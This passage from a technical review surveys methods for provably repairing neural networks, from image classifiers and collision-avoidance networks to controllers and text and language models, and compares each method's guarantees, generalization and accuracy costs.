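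Linear regions are probably too small for the patches to do better. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) found that, in a digit-recognition network with 98% accuracy, each of the 10,000 test images lay in a different region. For the median image, the nearest border was 0.0006 away. Changing a single well-chosen pixel by about 0.005, or just over one gray level out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, was enough to move the image out of its region.

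Larger networks have even smaller regions. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) found that the average distance to the nearest border stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n throughout training, where n is the number of nodes. For a network with 512 hidden nodes, like the one Fu and Li repaired, that is roughly 0.001 to 0.003.

A patch can therefore miss even near-copies of the image it was made for. Chi and colleagues tested this with adversarial images, which are altered slightly so that the network mislabels them. They used REASSURE to correct the network on one altered version of each image, then tested the repaired network on ten other altered versions. On two fully connected digit-recognition networks, REASSURE fixed between 0.3% and 10.8% of the other versions, depending on the size of the alterations and the number of repairs. It did better on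 a convolutional network, fixing up to 51% when the alterations were small.

Patching every faulty region is more feasible when a network has few inputs. The simplified collision-avoidance network has only three, and REASSURE could patch all 87 faulty regions that Fu and Li found under the rule. That isn't possible for image networks, which have far too many faulty regions to list.

Training can make linear regions larger, as *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) also proposes. Lee and colleagues' training method in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* moved the borders about ten times farther away without reducing accuracy, but the test images still occupied 9,986 different regions. Accepting a one-point drop in accuracy reduced that number to 8,523, but some regions then contained both 1s and 7s. A patch that forced the label "1" on such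 a region would correct the 1s but mislabel the 7s, so larger regions would let a patch generalize only where all inputs in the region should get the same label.

### Patches add up

Each patch also makes the network bigger. In the collision-avoidance test, a patch added 66 parameters on average to a network of about 3,000. Patches were this small only because Fu and Li removed redundant inequalities, which cut the average number per region from 125 to about 3. At 66 parameters each, 87 patches add more than 5,700 and nearly triple the network's size. The decoupled method always doubles the network's size, so REASSURE adds fewer parameters only when it repairs up to about 45 regions.

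The problem is much worse for images. A region of the digit network can have 512 inequalities over 784 pixels, which is about 400,000 numbers before any are removed. The original network has about 270,000 parameters.

For large networks, Fu and Li start the patch at an inner layer. The first part of the network turns the input into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and the patch corrects a linear region of those features. On AlexNet they started at the third-from-last hidden layer, where a patch added about 500,000 parameters on average. Starting from the pixels would have required roughly a thousand times as many, which is several times the size of AlexNet.

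But the guarantee then no longer covers inputs. The patch still leaves distant features unchanged, but two very different photos can have features in the same region, and a patch meant for one will change the output for the other. This is probably why REASSURE lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 1.8 points, whereas patches at the input would have left the output for almost every other photo unchanged. Fu and Li suggest that the same overlap could help a repair generalize, but they didn't test this.

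### Patching a neighborhood instead of a region

Researchers have since used patch networks for other purposes. *PRUNE* (2025), for instance, uses them to make a network forget particular training data, which is called unlearning. Chi and colleagues' method, PatchPro, addresses the problem of tiny regions by repairing a whole neighborhood of an image, meaning every version in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount r. Such a neighborhood can contain an enormous number of linear regions.

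PatchPro stores the original images and uses a separate check, called an indicator, to test whether a new input falls in one of their neighborhoods. If it does, the system adds the matching patch's output to the network's. Memory-based edits of language models also keep corrections outside the model and apply them only to matching inputs.

PatchPro trains a patch using a verification tool that computes an upper bound on how far each wrong label's score can exceed the right label's score anywhere in the neighborhood. Training lowers these bounds. Once they are all below zero, the patch provably gives the right label throughout the neighborhood. If the bounds are too loose to fall below zero, PatchPro splits the neighborhood into smaller boxes and continues.

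The table shows Chi and colleagues' results for 100 repaired images on the larger of their two fully connected digit networks, with r = 0.05. The third column covers other altered versions of the same images, and the last column gives drawdown in percentage points.

| Method | Listed faults fixed | Other faults in the same neighborhoods fixed | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| REASSURE (Fu and Li) | 100% | 9.6% | 0.0 |
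| Decoupled network (Sotoudeh and Thakur) | 100% | 63.3% | 0.8 |
| Architecture-preserving repair (Tao and colleagues) | 100% | 67.4% | 16.0 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 90.0% | −0.1 |
| PatchPro (Chi and colleagues) | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

The first three methods all come with proofs, and among them, those that generalized better also did more damage. Adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images, generalized well here without losing accuracy, but it did not fix 22 of the 100 listed faults. It also did much worse with larger alterations.

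PatchPro's perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because every image in a neighborhood needs the same label and a patch could succeed by adding a large constant to that label's score. The difficult part is recognizing which neighborhood an input belongs to, which the indicator does by comparing the input with stored images. In effect, PatchPro is a lookup table whose entries are neighborhoods instead of single points. It is still useful, and the proof is valid for every listed neighborhood, but the patches alone don't help with images outside those neighborhoods.

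To help with those images, Chi and colleagues gave up strict locality. For an unlisted image, PatchPro adds up all the patches trained for the label that the original network predicts. On the same digit network, 97.2% of 10,000 test images then kept their correct label under a strong attack, compared with none after REASSURE's repair.

However, the test gave PatchPro information it wouldn't have in use. PatchPro chose the patches based on the clean image, then kept them fixed while the attack altered the image. A deployed system would receive only the altered image, and if the original network mislabeled it, PatchPro would add the patches for the wrong label. In tests on two networks for small color photos, 93.4% of images were still classified correctly under attack for one network and 88.3% for the other in every setting, exactly the networks' accuracy on clean photos. These results would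 be expected if the patches simply kept the network's answer to the clean image. Chi and colleagues suggest adding a detector for altered images and acknowledge that PatchPro may choose the wrong patches when the original network misclassifies an input.

PatchPro also provides no proof for large networks. The verification tool's bounds become too loose over many layers, so the patch starts near the end of the network, as in Fu and Li's AlexNet test. PatchPro estimates the range of features for a neighborhood from a sample of altered images. The repairs withstood all of Chi and colleagues' attacks on the listed neighborhoods, but an image whose features fall outside the sampled range could still get the wrong label.

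## Do repairs scale to larger networks and wider input regions?

Provable repair now works on large image-recognition networks if the repair set is a finite list of images. Proofs about whole regions are much harder to scale. Several methods check a region by its corners, and the number of corners doubles with each dimension. A box in 16 dimensions has 65,536 corners. If every pixel in a 784-pixel image of a digit can vary, the box has about 10²³⁶ corners.

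### The cost of fixing every switch

Tao and colleagues' method, APRNN, keeps the network's architecture. It changes the weights of one layer, along with the constants of that layer and all later ones. Extra constraints ensure that each ReLU node that is on or off for a listed input stays that way after the repair. A linear program can then find the smallest repair, as in a decoupled network.

In Tao and colleagues' example, the output must lie between −0.1 and 0.1 at x = −1.5 and x = −0.5, but the network outputs 0.25 and −0.25 at those points. Only one of the three hidden nodes is on there. It computes max(0, −x), and the network halves the result and subtracts 0.5. If the node's weight changes to w and the output constant to b, the outputs become −0.75w + b and −0.25w + b, and the node stays on as long as w is negative. The repair changes w from −1 to −0.4 and b from −0.5 to −0.2, which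 gives outputs of 0.1 and −0.1.

The extra constraints are stricter than the specification. They exclude repairs that turn a node off, even though such a repair might also work, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that no repair exists.

To repair a region, APRNN requires the same on-off pattern at every corner, so the whole region must lie within a single linear region of the repaired network. This is a demanding constraint when linear regions are as small as Hanin and Rolnick found. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, tested APRNN on regions around handwritten digits. For one 16-dimensional region, the linear program had over a billion coefficients and took more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory to solve. Two of 20 such repairs failed, and the worst successful one lowered accuracy by 20 points.

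### Large networks, finite lists

When a repair covers a finite list of inputs instead of a region, there are no corners to check, so the main obstacle is the size of the network. Nawas, Tao and Thakur deal with this in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* by repairing only the last layer. Although a vision transformer processes patches of an image with smooth functions, repairing its last layer is still a linear program.

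Even this linear program can be too large. One tested network, ViT-B/16, chooses among 1,000 labels, and its last layer receives 768 numbers. Repairing it on 700 images therefore involves 769,000 unknowns and about 700,000 constraints. Nawas and colleagues' 2024 method, PRoViT, changes only the weights of labels that appear in the repair set. For each image, the right label's new score must exceed the new scores of the other labels in the repair set and the highest score that any label had before the repair. Labels outside the repair set keep their old scores, so none of them can outscore the right label.

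The 700 images had 14 different labels, which reduced the problem to 10,766 unknowns and about 10,500 constraints. PRoViT solved it in 261 seconds, while the full program took 28,115 seconds and ran out of memory on larger repair sets.

In their largest test on ViT-L/32, a bigger transformer, Nawas and colleagues repaired the network on 10,000 photos from 20 labels, altered to show fog, frost, snow or excessive brightness. The repair took 52 minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by 0.02 points. Accuracy on other altered photos with the same labels rose by 31.7 points. Fine-tuning the last layer before solving the linear program increased this gain to 37.8 points, but accuracy on ordinary photos then fell by 0.74 points.

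These gains may overstate how well the repairs generalize, because the test photos all had labels from the repair set. A repair that favored those 20 labels in bad weather would score well on this test, even if it made the network mistake a dog in fog for a traffic light. The drawdown test would not detect that error because it used unaltered photos.

The low drawdown also depends on the architecture. When Nawas and colleagues used the same linear program to repair ResNet152, an older type of image network, on 2,000 photos, its accuracy on ordinary photos fell by 11.3 points. They leave explaining the drop to future work.

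### Moving the features instead of the decision

The late layers of a network turn features into a decision, and changing them can affect the decision for many inputs. Ma and colleagues' method, ProRepair, changes the early layers instead. For each faulty input, it finds a small box of features that all lead to an allowed output, then trains the early layers until the input's features fall inside that box.

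The search starts with a box around the input's current features. ProRepair computes bounds on the outputs for the whole box by replacing each ReLU with a straight line above it and another below it. For example, if a node's sum z lies between −1 and 3, the upper line is 3(z + 1)/4. This line matches the ReLU at both ends, but at z = 0 it gives 0.75 and the ReLU gives 0. If the bounds allow a forbidden output, ProRepair moves the center of the box to the point that most improves the failing bounds and repeats the check. Once the bounds prove that every point in the box gives an allowed output, training moves the input's features toward the center. The later layers don't change, so the proof for the box remains valid.

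For a region, ProRepair looks for the input that breaks the rule most and repairs it in this way. A verification tool then tries to prove that the rule holds for the whole region. If the proof fails, ProRepair cuts the region in half and continues with both halves. Smaller regions are easier to verify because the straight lines fit better, and some nodes, such as one whose sum lies between 0 and 3, need no approximation. ProRepair chooses where to cut by multiplying the region's width in each dimension by that dimension's estimated influence on the output.

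Ma and colleagues tested this on 36 collision-avoidance networks that broke Katz and colleagues' rule that "clear of conflict" must not be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. ProRepair repaired all 36, each in under 21 seconds, using between 22 and 445 subregions. APRNN, the best earlier method for regions, repaired 8, even though the researchers first divided the inputs into more than 500 subregions for it. The researchers didn't measure how much other advice changed, because the networks' training and test data aren't public.

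A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants during training so that any image containing a certain trigger gets the attacker's chosen label. Each repair set for removing a backdoor contained 50 images with the trigger. In one case study, APRNN lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 40 points, while ProRepair lowered it by 1.5. ProRepair kept the features of different classes well separated, whereas APRNN's new late layers merged them.

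The gap varies widely between networks. The table gives percentages for four of the 24 main tests. "Triggered images" are other images with the same trigger, and the score is the share that the repaired network labels correctly.

| Network, images and trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy, APRNN | Accuracy, ProRepair | Triggered images, APRNN | Triggered images, ProRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
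| ResNet18, traffic signs, blended pattern | 98.5 | 58.5 | 97.2 | 6.6 | 89.8 |
| VGG11, house numbers, blended pattern | 94.8 | 32.4 | 94.2 | 41.3 | 82.9 |
| ResNet18, photos in 10 classes, pixel patch | 93.6 | 92.9 | 90.5 | 30.2 | 89.8 |
| ResNet18, photos in 100 classes, blended pattern | 75.5 | 58.8 | 70.6 | 2.1 | 32.8 |

APRNN preserved accuracy better than ProRepair in the third test, but its repair barely generalized. ProRepair generalized much better in all four tests, although in the last one the repaired network still misclassified two-thirds of the triggered images. ProRepair's repairs took one or two seconds, compared with minutes for APRNN. For a list of 50 images, running the repaired network on each one is enough to prove that the repair works on them.

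ProRepair can also handle regions with far more dimensions. On a network for small color photos, it repaired all 50 regions with 40 dimensions and 41 of 50 with 160, whereas APRNN could handle at most nine dimensions. It also repaired 49 of 50 regions in which all 784 pixels of a digit image could vary, but only by 0.001 each. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

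According to Ma and colleagues, the computation ProRepair needs grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width. Their calculation treats the number of subregions as a constant, capped at 10,000. In high dimensions, that number can become the bottleneck, and they acknowledge that ProRepair may keep splitting a region without ever proving that the rule holds.

### Rules that compare two inputs

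Some rules apply to pairs of inputs anywhere in a large region, such as global robustness, which requires that any two inputs that are similar enough get similar outputs. In *REGLO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues look for steep slopes instead of searching through pairs. If the output changes by more than 0.1 while the input moves by 0.05, the slope must exceed 2 somewhere between the two inputs. The slope is constant within each of the network's linear regions, so a solver can find the steep regions one at a time.

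REGLO then computes the smallest change to the last layer's weights that provably fixes the regions it has found. The change can make other regions too steep, so the method repeats the search. Fu and colleagues show that, for ReLU networks, it finds a repair whenever one exists. This doesn't guarantee a useful repair, because setting all the last layer's weights to zero always satisfies the rule but makes the network give every input the same output. Only REGLO's preference for small weight changes discourages such repairs, and it doesn't guarantee accuracy.

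### Searching without a proof

Other methods give up the proof and search directly for better weights. To keep the search small, they first locate the neurons that seem responsible for the fault. Two earlier examples, Arachne and CARE, use particle swarm search, in which a group of candidate solutions moves toward the best ones found so far. CARE chooses neurons by estimating their causal effect on the fault.

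Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, choose neurons by Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a team's result among its members. A member's Shapley value is the average difference it makes by joining the team, across every order in which the members could join. Computing exact values is infeasible for a large network, so the researchers use a fast approximation. For a backdoor, they compare each neuron's Shapley value in the faulty network with its value in a clean one and select the neurons whose values differ most.

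Their method, SHARPEN, then draws random changes to those neurons' weights from a bell-shaped distribution. It scores each change by how much of the fault remains, how much accuracy is lost, how far the neurons' activity is from normal, and how large the change is. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the best changes and draws again. The search requires no gradients, so it works with any activation function.

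On VGG13, an image network, SHARPEN reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks by an average of 98.7% and lowered accuracy by about one point. Repairing the larger VGG16 took 181 seconds, compared with more than 39,000 seconds for CARE. But SHARPEN locates the fault using a clean version of the network, which victims of backdoor attacks rarely have. A victim who had one could use it instead of repairing the compromised network.

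Sun and colleagues also report that their repairs reduced the success of adversarial attacks by 95% on one network and 99.8% on another. They tested the repairs on altered images that they had set aside, all made by attacking the original networks. A real attacker would attack the repaired network, which is a harder test.

Search no longer has a clear advantage in network size, since ProRepair also repairs networks such as ResNet18 in seconds. But search allows a wider range of goals, because it can target anything an engineer can measure. For example, SHARPEN reduced differences between the predictions for demographic groups by an average of 78% and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. A specification for individual inputs can't express this goal, because the differences are a property of a whole population. However, after a search, the engineer knows only how the repaired network performed on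 a test sample.

### Controllers

A controller acts repeatedly, so changing one action alters every later state. The faulty action may also come well before the accident. For example, a car approaching an obstacle may be going too fast for braking to help, so the repair has to change an action several steps earlier.

A new trajectory can also break behavior that was already safe. *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the possible starting states into regions and first verifies which ones always lead to success. Its method, ISAR, makes random weight changes and keeps those that improve a failed region, occasionally accepting a worse result to avoid getting stuck. A steep penalty discourages changes that bring a verified region close to failure, and the verifier checks the result. ISAR was the only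 method tested that preserved every verified region. It repaired 81.4% of the failed regions for an underwater vehicle, but only 23.5% for mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must climb a hill.

Two papers from November 2026 confine the change to part of the state space. The first, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026), repairs controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. Its method, ReachECO, computes boxes that contain every state the system could reach at each step. If the action in a box could lead to an accident, ReachECO looks for a safe alternative. If there is none, it goes back a step and looks for an action after which every possible next box still has a safe option. A solver then chooses one action for each cell being repaired that satisfies all these requirements.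 Actions in all other cells stay the same, although the system may now visit different cells.

Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on three tasks:

- **Cruise control.** A car must not hit the car in front. ReachECO made all five controllers provably safe for unlimited time, in about 19 seconds each, and changed 12.6% of the cells. Their average reward, a score for how well they drive, rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When the researchers specified in advance which states make a collision unavoidable, the repair took 2 seconds and changed 8.2% of the cells. Repeated fine-tuning and verification with the same information took 25 seconds and changed 97%.
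- **Docking.** A spacecraft must dock safely, which can take more than 850 steps. Certifying three controllers took between 15 and 65 minutes. The least safe one succeeded in only 75.9% of simulated runs before the repair, which changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The controllers' average rewards stayed the same or rose slightly.
- **Steering.** A car must reach a goal without hitting two obstacles. The original controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, after which the controller passed. The danger may have been real but rare, or the boxes may have included states that the car can't actually reach.

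The number of action sequences to search also grows exponentially with the number of steps a repair looks ahead. In the cruise-control test, some repairs required looking at least 11 steps ahead. With 11 possible actions per step, 11 steps give up to 285 billion sequences. The search became feasible only when Kresse and colleagues limited the alternatives to full braking. This works for cruise control, but many systems have no single action that is always the safest.

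In the second paper, *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) repair the safety proof as well as the controller. The proof is a barrier certificate, a function B of the system's state that is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. It must also satisfy B(next state) ≤ λB(current state) for some λ between 0 and 1. B therefore starts at or below zero and stays there, so the system can never reach an unsafe state.

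A new obstacle invalidates the certificate, because B may not be positive there. Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old controller and certificate outside it. Inside the box, they first try to reuse the old certificate, a neural network, by solving a linear program for its last layer. If that fails, they adjust the controller too, and if that also fails, they retrain both for the box alone. Finally, they check that the two certificates are compatible wherever the system can enter or leave the box.

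They tested the method on four small control systems and added five obstacles to each, one after another. The table gives running times in seconds for the first three.

| System | Full retraining, first obstacle | Local repair, first obstacle | Local repair, second | Local repair, third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 | 68 | 14 | 14 |
| B2 | 1,310 | 50 | 54 | 11 |
| Mountain car | 1,114 | 322 | 29 | 29 |
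| Pendulum | Failed | 932 | 83 | 86 |

Local repair succeeded for every obstacle, while full retraining did not succeed within its two-hour limit from the second obstacle on. Lv and colleagues report an average speedup of 17.3 times, but this is based on only three cases, with speedups from 3.5 to 26 times. The first repair can also be too slow for a system that has to keep running. It took 15 minutes for the pendulum. Later repairs are faster because they start from the previous repaired certificate. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original controller's.

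The size of the box also matters. For mountain car, the linear program alone was enough at the default size, but a box 40% larger required retraining and took about 400 seconds, and one 40% smaller made the repair fail. The linear program also checks its conditions on a grid of states, with a safety margin to cover the gaps between points. Mountain car has only two state variables, position and speed, so a grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points. With six variables, it would have a trillion.

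## Can language models be repaired with guarantees?

Researchers can guarantee that a repaired language model gives the right label to every text on a list, or that it ranks one word above another at particular points in its output. They can't yet guarantee that it stops writing harmful text. Unlike the proofs for collision-avoidance rules, neither guarantee covers a whole region of inputs.

### Repairing text classifiers

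WARP repairs models that classify text. Hsu and colleagues tested it on two small language models, BERT and DistilBERT. The two tasks were deciding whether a review is positive or negative and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which is called entailment. The repair sets contained adversarial texts, which an attacker has reworded slightly without changing the meaning.

Here, the logit gap is the correct label's logit minus the highest logit among the other labels. WARP aims for a gap of at least 1 on every text in the repair set. On every protected text, the old label must keep a gap of at least 0.3.

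These requirements would be linear if WARP changed only the last layer, as Nawas and colleagues do for vision transformers. But with two labels, that layer has only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, which Hsu and colleagues consider too few for a long list of repairs, so WARP changes the layer before it, which has about 590,000 weights. Each change is restricted to a low-rank correction with 1,536 unknowns, so WARP gains less freedom than the larger layer suggests, although it can use new directions each time it repeats the calculation.

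An activation function is now applied between the changed weights and the logits, so the gap is no longer linear in the weights. WARP approximates the activation function by its tangent. For example, at an input of 1, tanh has a value of 0.76 and a slope of 0.42. If a repair raises the input to 2, the tangent gives an output of 1.18, but the real output is 0.96. Sotoudeh and Thakur's decoupled networks avoid this error by building the tangent into the repaired network. WARP keeps the ordinary network and repeats the calculation from the new weights.

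Each round solves this problem:

minimize (ρ/2)‖β‖² + λ(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)

subject to

- gᵢ + aᵢ·β + ξᵢ ≥ 1 for every text i in the repair set
- gₚ + aₚ·β ≥ 0.3 for every protected text p
- ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here β is the list of weight changes, g is a text's current gap, and a is how much the gap changes per unit of change in each weight. The ξ terms allow a repair to fall short in one round, with a penalty set by λ. The constraints on protected texts have no ξ terms. Because the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, this is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently.

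After each round, WARP computes the gaps on the true network and stops once every text in the repair set has a gap of at least 1, which took four to six rounds. The guarantee for the repair set therefore comes from this final check and doesn't depend on the approximation. For the protected set, the approximation left 2 of 800 gaps slightly below 0.3 in one test and 14 of 800 in another, but all the labels were still right.

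### What the classifier results show

WARP got 100% of the repair set and 100% of the protected set right in all four tests. LoRA fixed only 45.5% to 91.9% of the repair set. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every layer, fixed all of the repair set and kept at least 98% of the protected set right, reaching 100% in one test. Any network that passes the final check has the same guarantee about its labels, however an engineer found the weights, so WARP's advantage is that it passed in all four tests.

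The table gives accuracy in percent on new adversarial texts and on ordinary texts outside the protected set.

| Task and model | Adversarial, before | Adversarial, LoRA | Adversarial, full fine-tuning | Adversarial, WARP | Ordinary, LoRA | Ordinary, full fine-tuning | Ordinary, WARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, DistilBERT | 22.3 | 56.7 | 50.2 | 69.0 | 97.5 | 93.6 | 91.4 |
| Reviews, BERT | 23.2 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 98.0 | 93.8 | 92.7 |
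| Entailment, DistilBERT | 37.4 | 32.3 | 36.3 | 44.1 | 97.0 | 80.8 | 83.8 |
| Entailment, BERT | 39.3 | 40.6 | 40.1 | 47.9 | 99.0 | 87.4 | 86.2 |

On adversarial texts, WARP beat full fine-tuning by up to 18.8 points and LoRA by up to 12.3. The texts were new, but they came from the same six attack methods as the repair set, so the test doesn't cover new kinds of attack. On entailment, the repaired models were still wrong more than half the time. WARP also did more damage than LoRA on ordinary texts, where LoRA kept at least 97% accuracy.

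A further experiment shows how much the repair depends on the protected set. When Hsu and colleagues repaired DistilBERT on reviews with no protected texts, it got 79.5% of the adversarial reviews right but only 0.8% of the ordinary ones. It had in effect learned to reverse its answers. Just before the repair, it got 20.9% of the adversarial reviews right, so reversing every answer would have scored 79.1%. The repair has to change the model's answer on every text in the repair set, and reversing all its answers is a simple way to do that.

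Accuracy on ordinary reviews rose from 52.9% with 50 protected texts to 91.4% with 800 and 95.8% with 2,400, while accuracy on adversarial reviews fell to 64.3%. High accuracy on adversarial texts is therefore weak evidence of a successful repair unless accuracy on ordinary texts is also high.

### Damage that the tests leave out

In some models, changes to the chosen layer barely move the logit gap, which makes the constraints hard to satisfy. WARP therefore fine-tunes this layer and the last one before the repair, for up to 30 steps on eight texts, and keeps the version in which weight changes affect the gap most.

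Hsu and colleagues chose their test sets after this preparation step. The repair set contains only texts that the prepared model gets wrong, and the protected and ordinary sets contain only texts that it gets right. If the preparation broke the answer to an ordinary text, that text is excluded and the damage isn't counted.

The preparation broke some correct answers. The original BERT had correctly labeled 5 of the 50 texts in its entailment repair set, and the original DistilBERT 6 of its 108 reviews. These faults count among WARP's repairs, although its own preparation caused them. The results don't show how many ordinary texts the model mislabels because of the preparation. Measuring that would require comparing the final model with the original on texts chosen before the preparation and repair.

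WARP also guarantees that a repaired text keeps its label as long as the inputs to the repaired layer stay within a certain radius of their current values. This robustness guarantee had almost no bearing on real attacks. In the DistilBERT test on reviews, the typical adversarial text was about 37 times the radius away from the nearest repaired text, and only 5 of 1,207 were within 20 times the radius.

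### From labels to generated text

A classifier has one right label for each text, but a language model can continue a sentence in many acceptable ways. *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns this problem into a series of choices between tokens. It uses a separate toxicity classifier, which scores text from 0 to 1, to decide which choices are acceptable.

Suppose a model continues a prompt with "my neighbor is a complete idiot". The repair has four steps:

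1. FORGE scores the text after each new token and stops at the first point where the score exceeds 0.1. It then deletes each of the last five tokens in turn to find the one that contributes most to the score, here "idiot".
2. It takes the 30 tokens with the highest logits at that position, puts each one in place of "idiot", and scores the result. Tokens that keep the score above 0.1, such as "moron", count as toxic, and the others count as acceptable. The acceptable token with the highest logit, perhaps "mystery", becomes the target.
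3. It solves for a small weight change that raises the target's logit at least 0.1 above the logits of the leading toxic tokens.
4. It generates the whole continuation again and keeps the change unless the toxicity score has risen by more than 0.02. Otherwise it undoes the change, adds the toxic token to a list of tokens to suppress, and tries again.

FORGE then moves past the repaired position and looks for the next problem. It stops when the score no longer exceeds 0.1 at any point, or when it reaches a limit such as 15 repairs per prompt.

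The provable version of FORGE changes only the output layer. The logits are Wh, where W is the layer's weight matrix and h is the hidden state, a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the text so far. For a fixed h, the logit gap is therefore exactly linear in W, so the quadratic program needs no approximation. The program's constraints also protect earlier repairs and the model's token choices on 50 neutral prompts about subjects such as weather and geography.

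A second version replaces step 3 with null-space projection, a model-editing technique that changes middle layers in directions chosen to have little effect on neutral text.

### What the three certificates cover

Hsu and colleagues prove three statements, which they call certificates:

- After each change that FORGE keeps, the toxicity score of that prompt's continuation is at most 0.02 higher than before the change.
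- At each repaired position, the target's logit is at least 0.1 above the logit of every toxic token on the suppression list.
- At each protected position, the token that originally had the highest logit stays at least 0.1 above its listed competitor.

Both versions provide the first certificate, but only the quadratic program provides the other two.

The toxicity certificate allows the score to rise. Fifteen changes that each raise it by 0.02 would raise it by 0.30, so a continuation that started at 0.15 could end at 0.45. The repairs did much better than this bound. Only 9 of the 42 prompts in GPT-2's training set needed repair. FORGE kept 16 changes and undid one, and all nine continuations ended with no point above the threshold. But the check in step 4 covers only the prompt being repaired, so a later repair for another prompt could raise an earlier prompt's score again.

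The suppression certificate doesn't prove that the model will choose the target, or even an acceptable token. The program compares the target with only a few leading toxic tokens, so another toxic token could still have a higher logit than the target. The required logit lead is also only 0.1. That is enough when the model always picks the token with the highest logit, as it did in these tests. But many deployed models pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a toxic token that trails the target by 0.1 is still about 90% as likely to be picked (e^-0.1 ≈ 0.905).

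Both logit certificates also apply only to particular hidden states. Adding a word to the prompt or changing an earlier word in the continuation changes the hidden state, so a certificate for the twentieth token may apply to a text that the model no longer writes. GPT-2 normally also uses its output weights to turn input tokens into numbers. Unless an engineer separates the two uses, editing those weights can change the hidden state even when the text stays the same.

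*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves that an edit removed a skill for whole regions of inputs, but only in small networks.

### Results on five models

Hsu and colleagues tested FORGE on GPT-2 and four newer models with up to 3 billion parameters. They repaired the models using a few dozen prompts that mention people's gender or sex, and evaluated them on 1,886 other prompts of the same kind.

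They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to each actual next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The table shows percentage changes from the original model.

| Model | Bias, quadratic program | Toxicity, quadratic program | Perplexity, quadratic program | Bias, null-space | Toxicity, null-space | Perplexity, null-space |
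|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −72.3 | −70.9 | +7.4 | −94.1 | −91.4 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −79.0 | −75.5 | +6.9 | −77.5 | −71.6 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −87.9 | −90.1 | +6.3 | −77.8 | −70.5 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −80.0 | −87.3 | +20.4 | −99.5 | −88.0 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −70.4 | −75.9 | +11.9 | −98.7 | −93.7 | +10.5 |

The certificates don't cover any of the 1,886 evaluation prompts, so these reductions are test results, not guarantees. They are large for so few repairs, probably because the output layer uses the same weights for a word in every context. Making "idiot" less likely after one prompt therefore tends to make it less likely everywhere. That would also suppress the word where it is harmless, and a small rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text would hardly show whether this had happened.

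The version without logit certificates reduced bias more on GPT-2 and both Llama models and raised perplexity less on all five models, so adding the certificates didn't improve average behavior.

### Was the comparison with fine-tuning fair?

Full fine-tuning reduced bias by 84% to 97%, but it severely damaged the models, raising perplexity by 407% on GPT-2 and by more than 3,000% on each of the others. LoRA was unreliable, and on one model it made bias slightly worse. Both methods used the same few dozen prompts as FORGE and trained the model to make its own toxic continuations less likely.

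Much of the damage came from training for too long. When Hsu and colleagues stopped full fine-tuning on GPT-2 soon after perplexity had risen by 20%, bias was down 82.6% and perplexity was up 22.9%. This reduced bias more than the quadratic program did, but raised perplexity about three times as much. The null-space version was still better on both measures.

These results support using FORGE when an engineer has only a few failures and needs a quick fix. FORGE's results also varied less than fine-tuning's when the number of training prompts changed. But ordinary safety fine-tuning can use thousands of examples or more, and the tests don't show how FORGE compares with it.

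### One classifier guides and grades the repair

Hsu and colleagues measure success with the same toxicity score that FORGE uses to find faults, sort tokens and accept changes. They define bias as the sum of the distances between each group's average toxicity score and the overall average. If every group's score fell by 80%, this measure would also fall by 80%, even though the relative differences between groups would stay the same. In the quadratic-program version, bias and toxicity fell by similar percentages on every model, so its bias results add little to its toxicity results.

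A repair that exploits the classifier's mistakes would therefore score well. The classifier is a version of Detoxify that its developers trained to make fewer errors on harmless sentences that mention identity groups. But they acknowledge in Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* that even this version tends to flag insulting words regardless of intent, as in a complaint about having to write a "stupid essay". FORGE could lower the toxicity score by making the model express the same contempt in polite words.

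Earlier work suggests that this concern is real but that the gains are probably not all illusory. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered a model's output with one classifier, scored it with another, and asked people to rate it. The human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen. But after the strongest interventions, most of the texts that the scoring classifier still rated as very likely toxic were harmless according to the human raters. In one model trained on heavily filtered text, 30.2% of the outputs with a toxicity score above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

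Filtering the training data also made the models worse at predicting text about marginalized groups. FORGE's prompts are about gender and sex, where this side effect matters most. Hsu and colleagues report neither human ratings nor scores from a second classifier, either of which would better show whether the repair makes the output less hostile or only removes certain words.

### Bounding side effects by sampling

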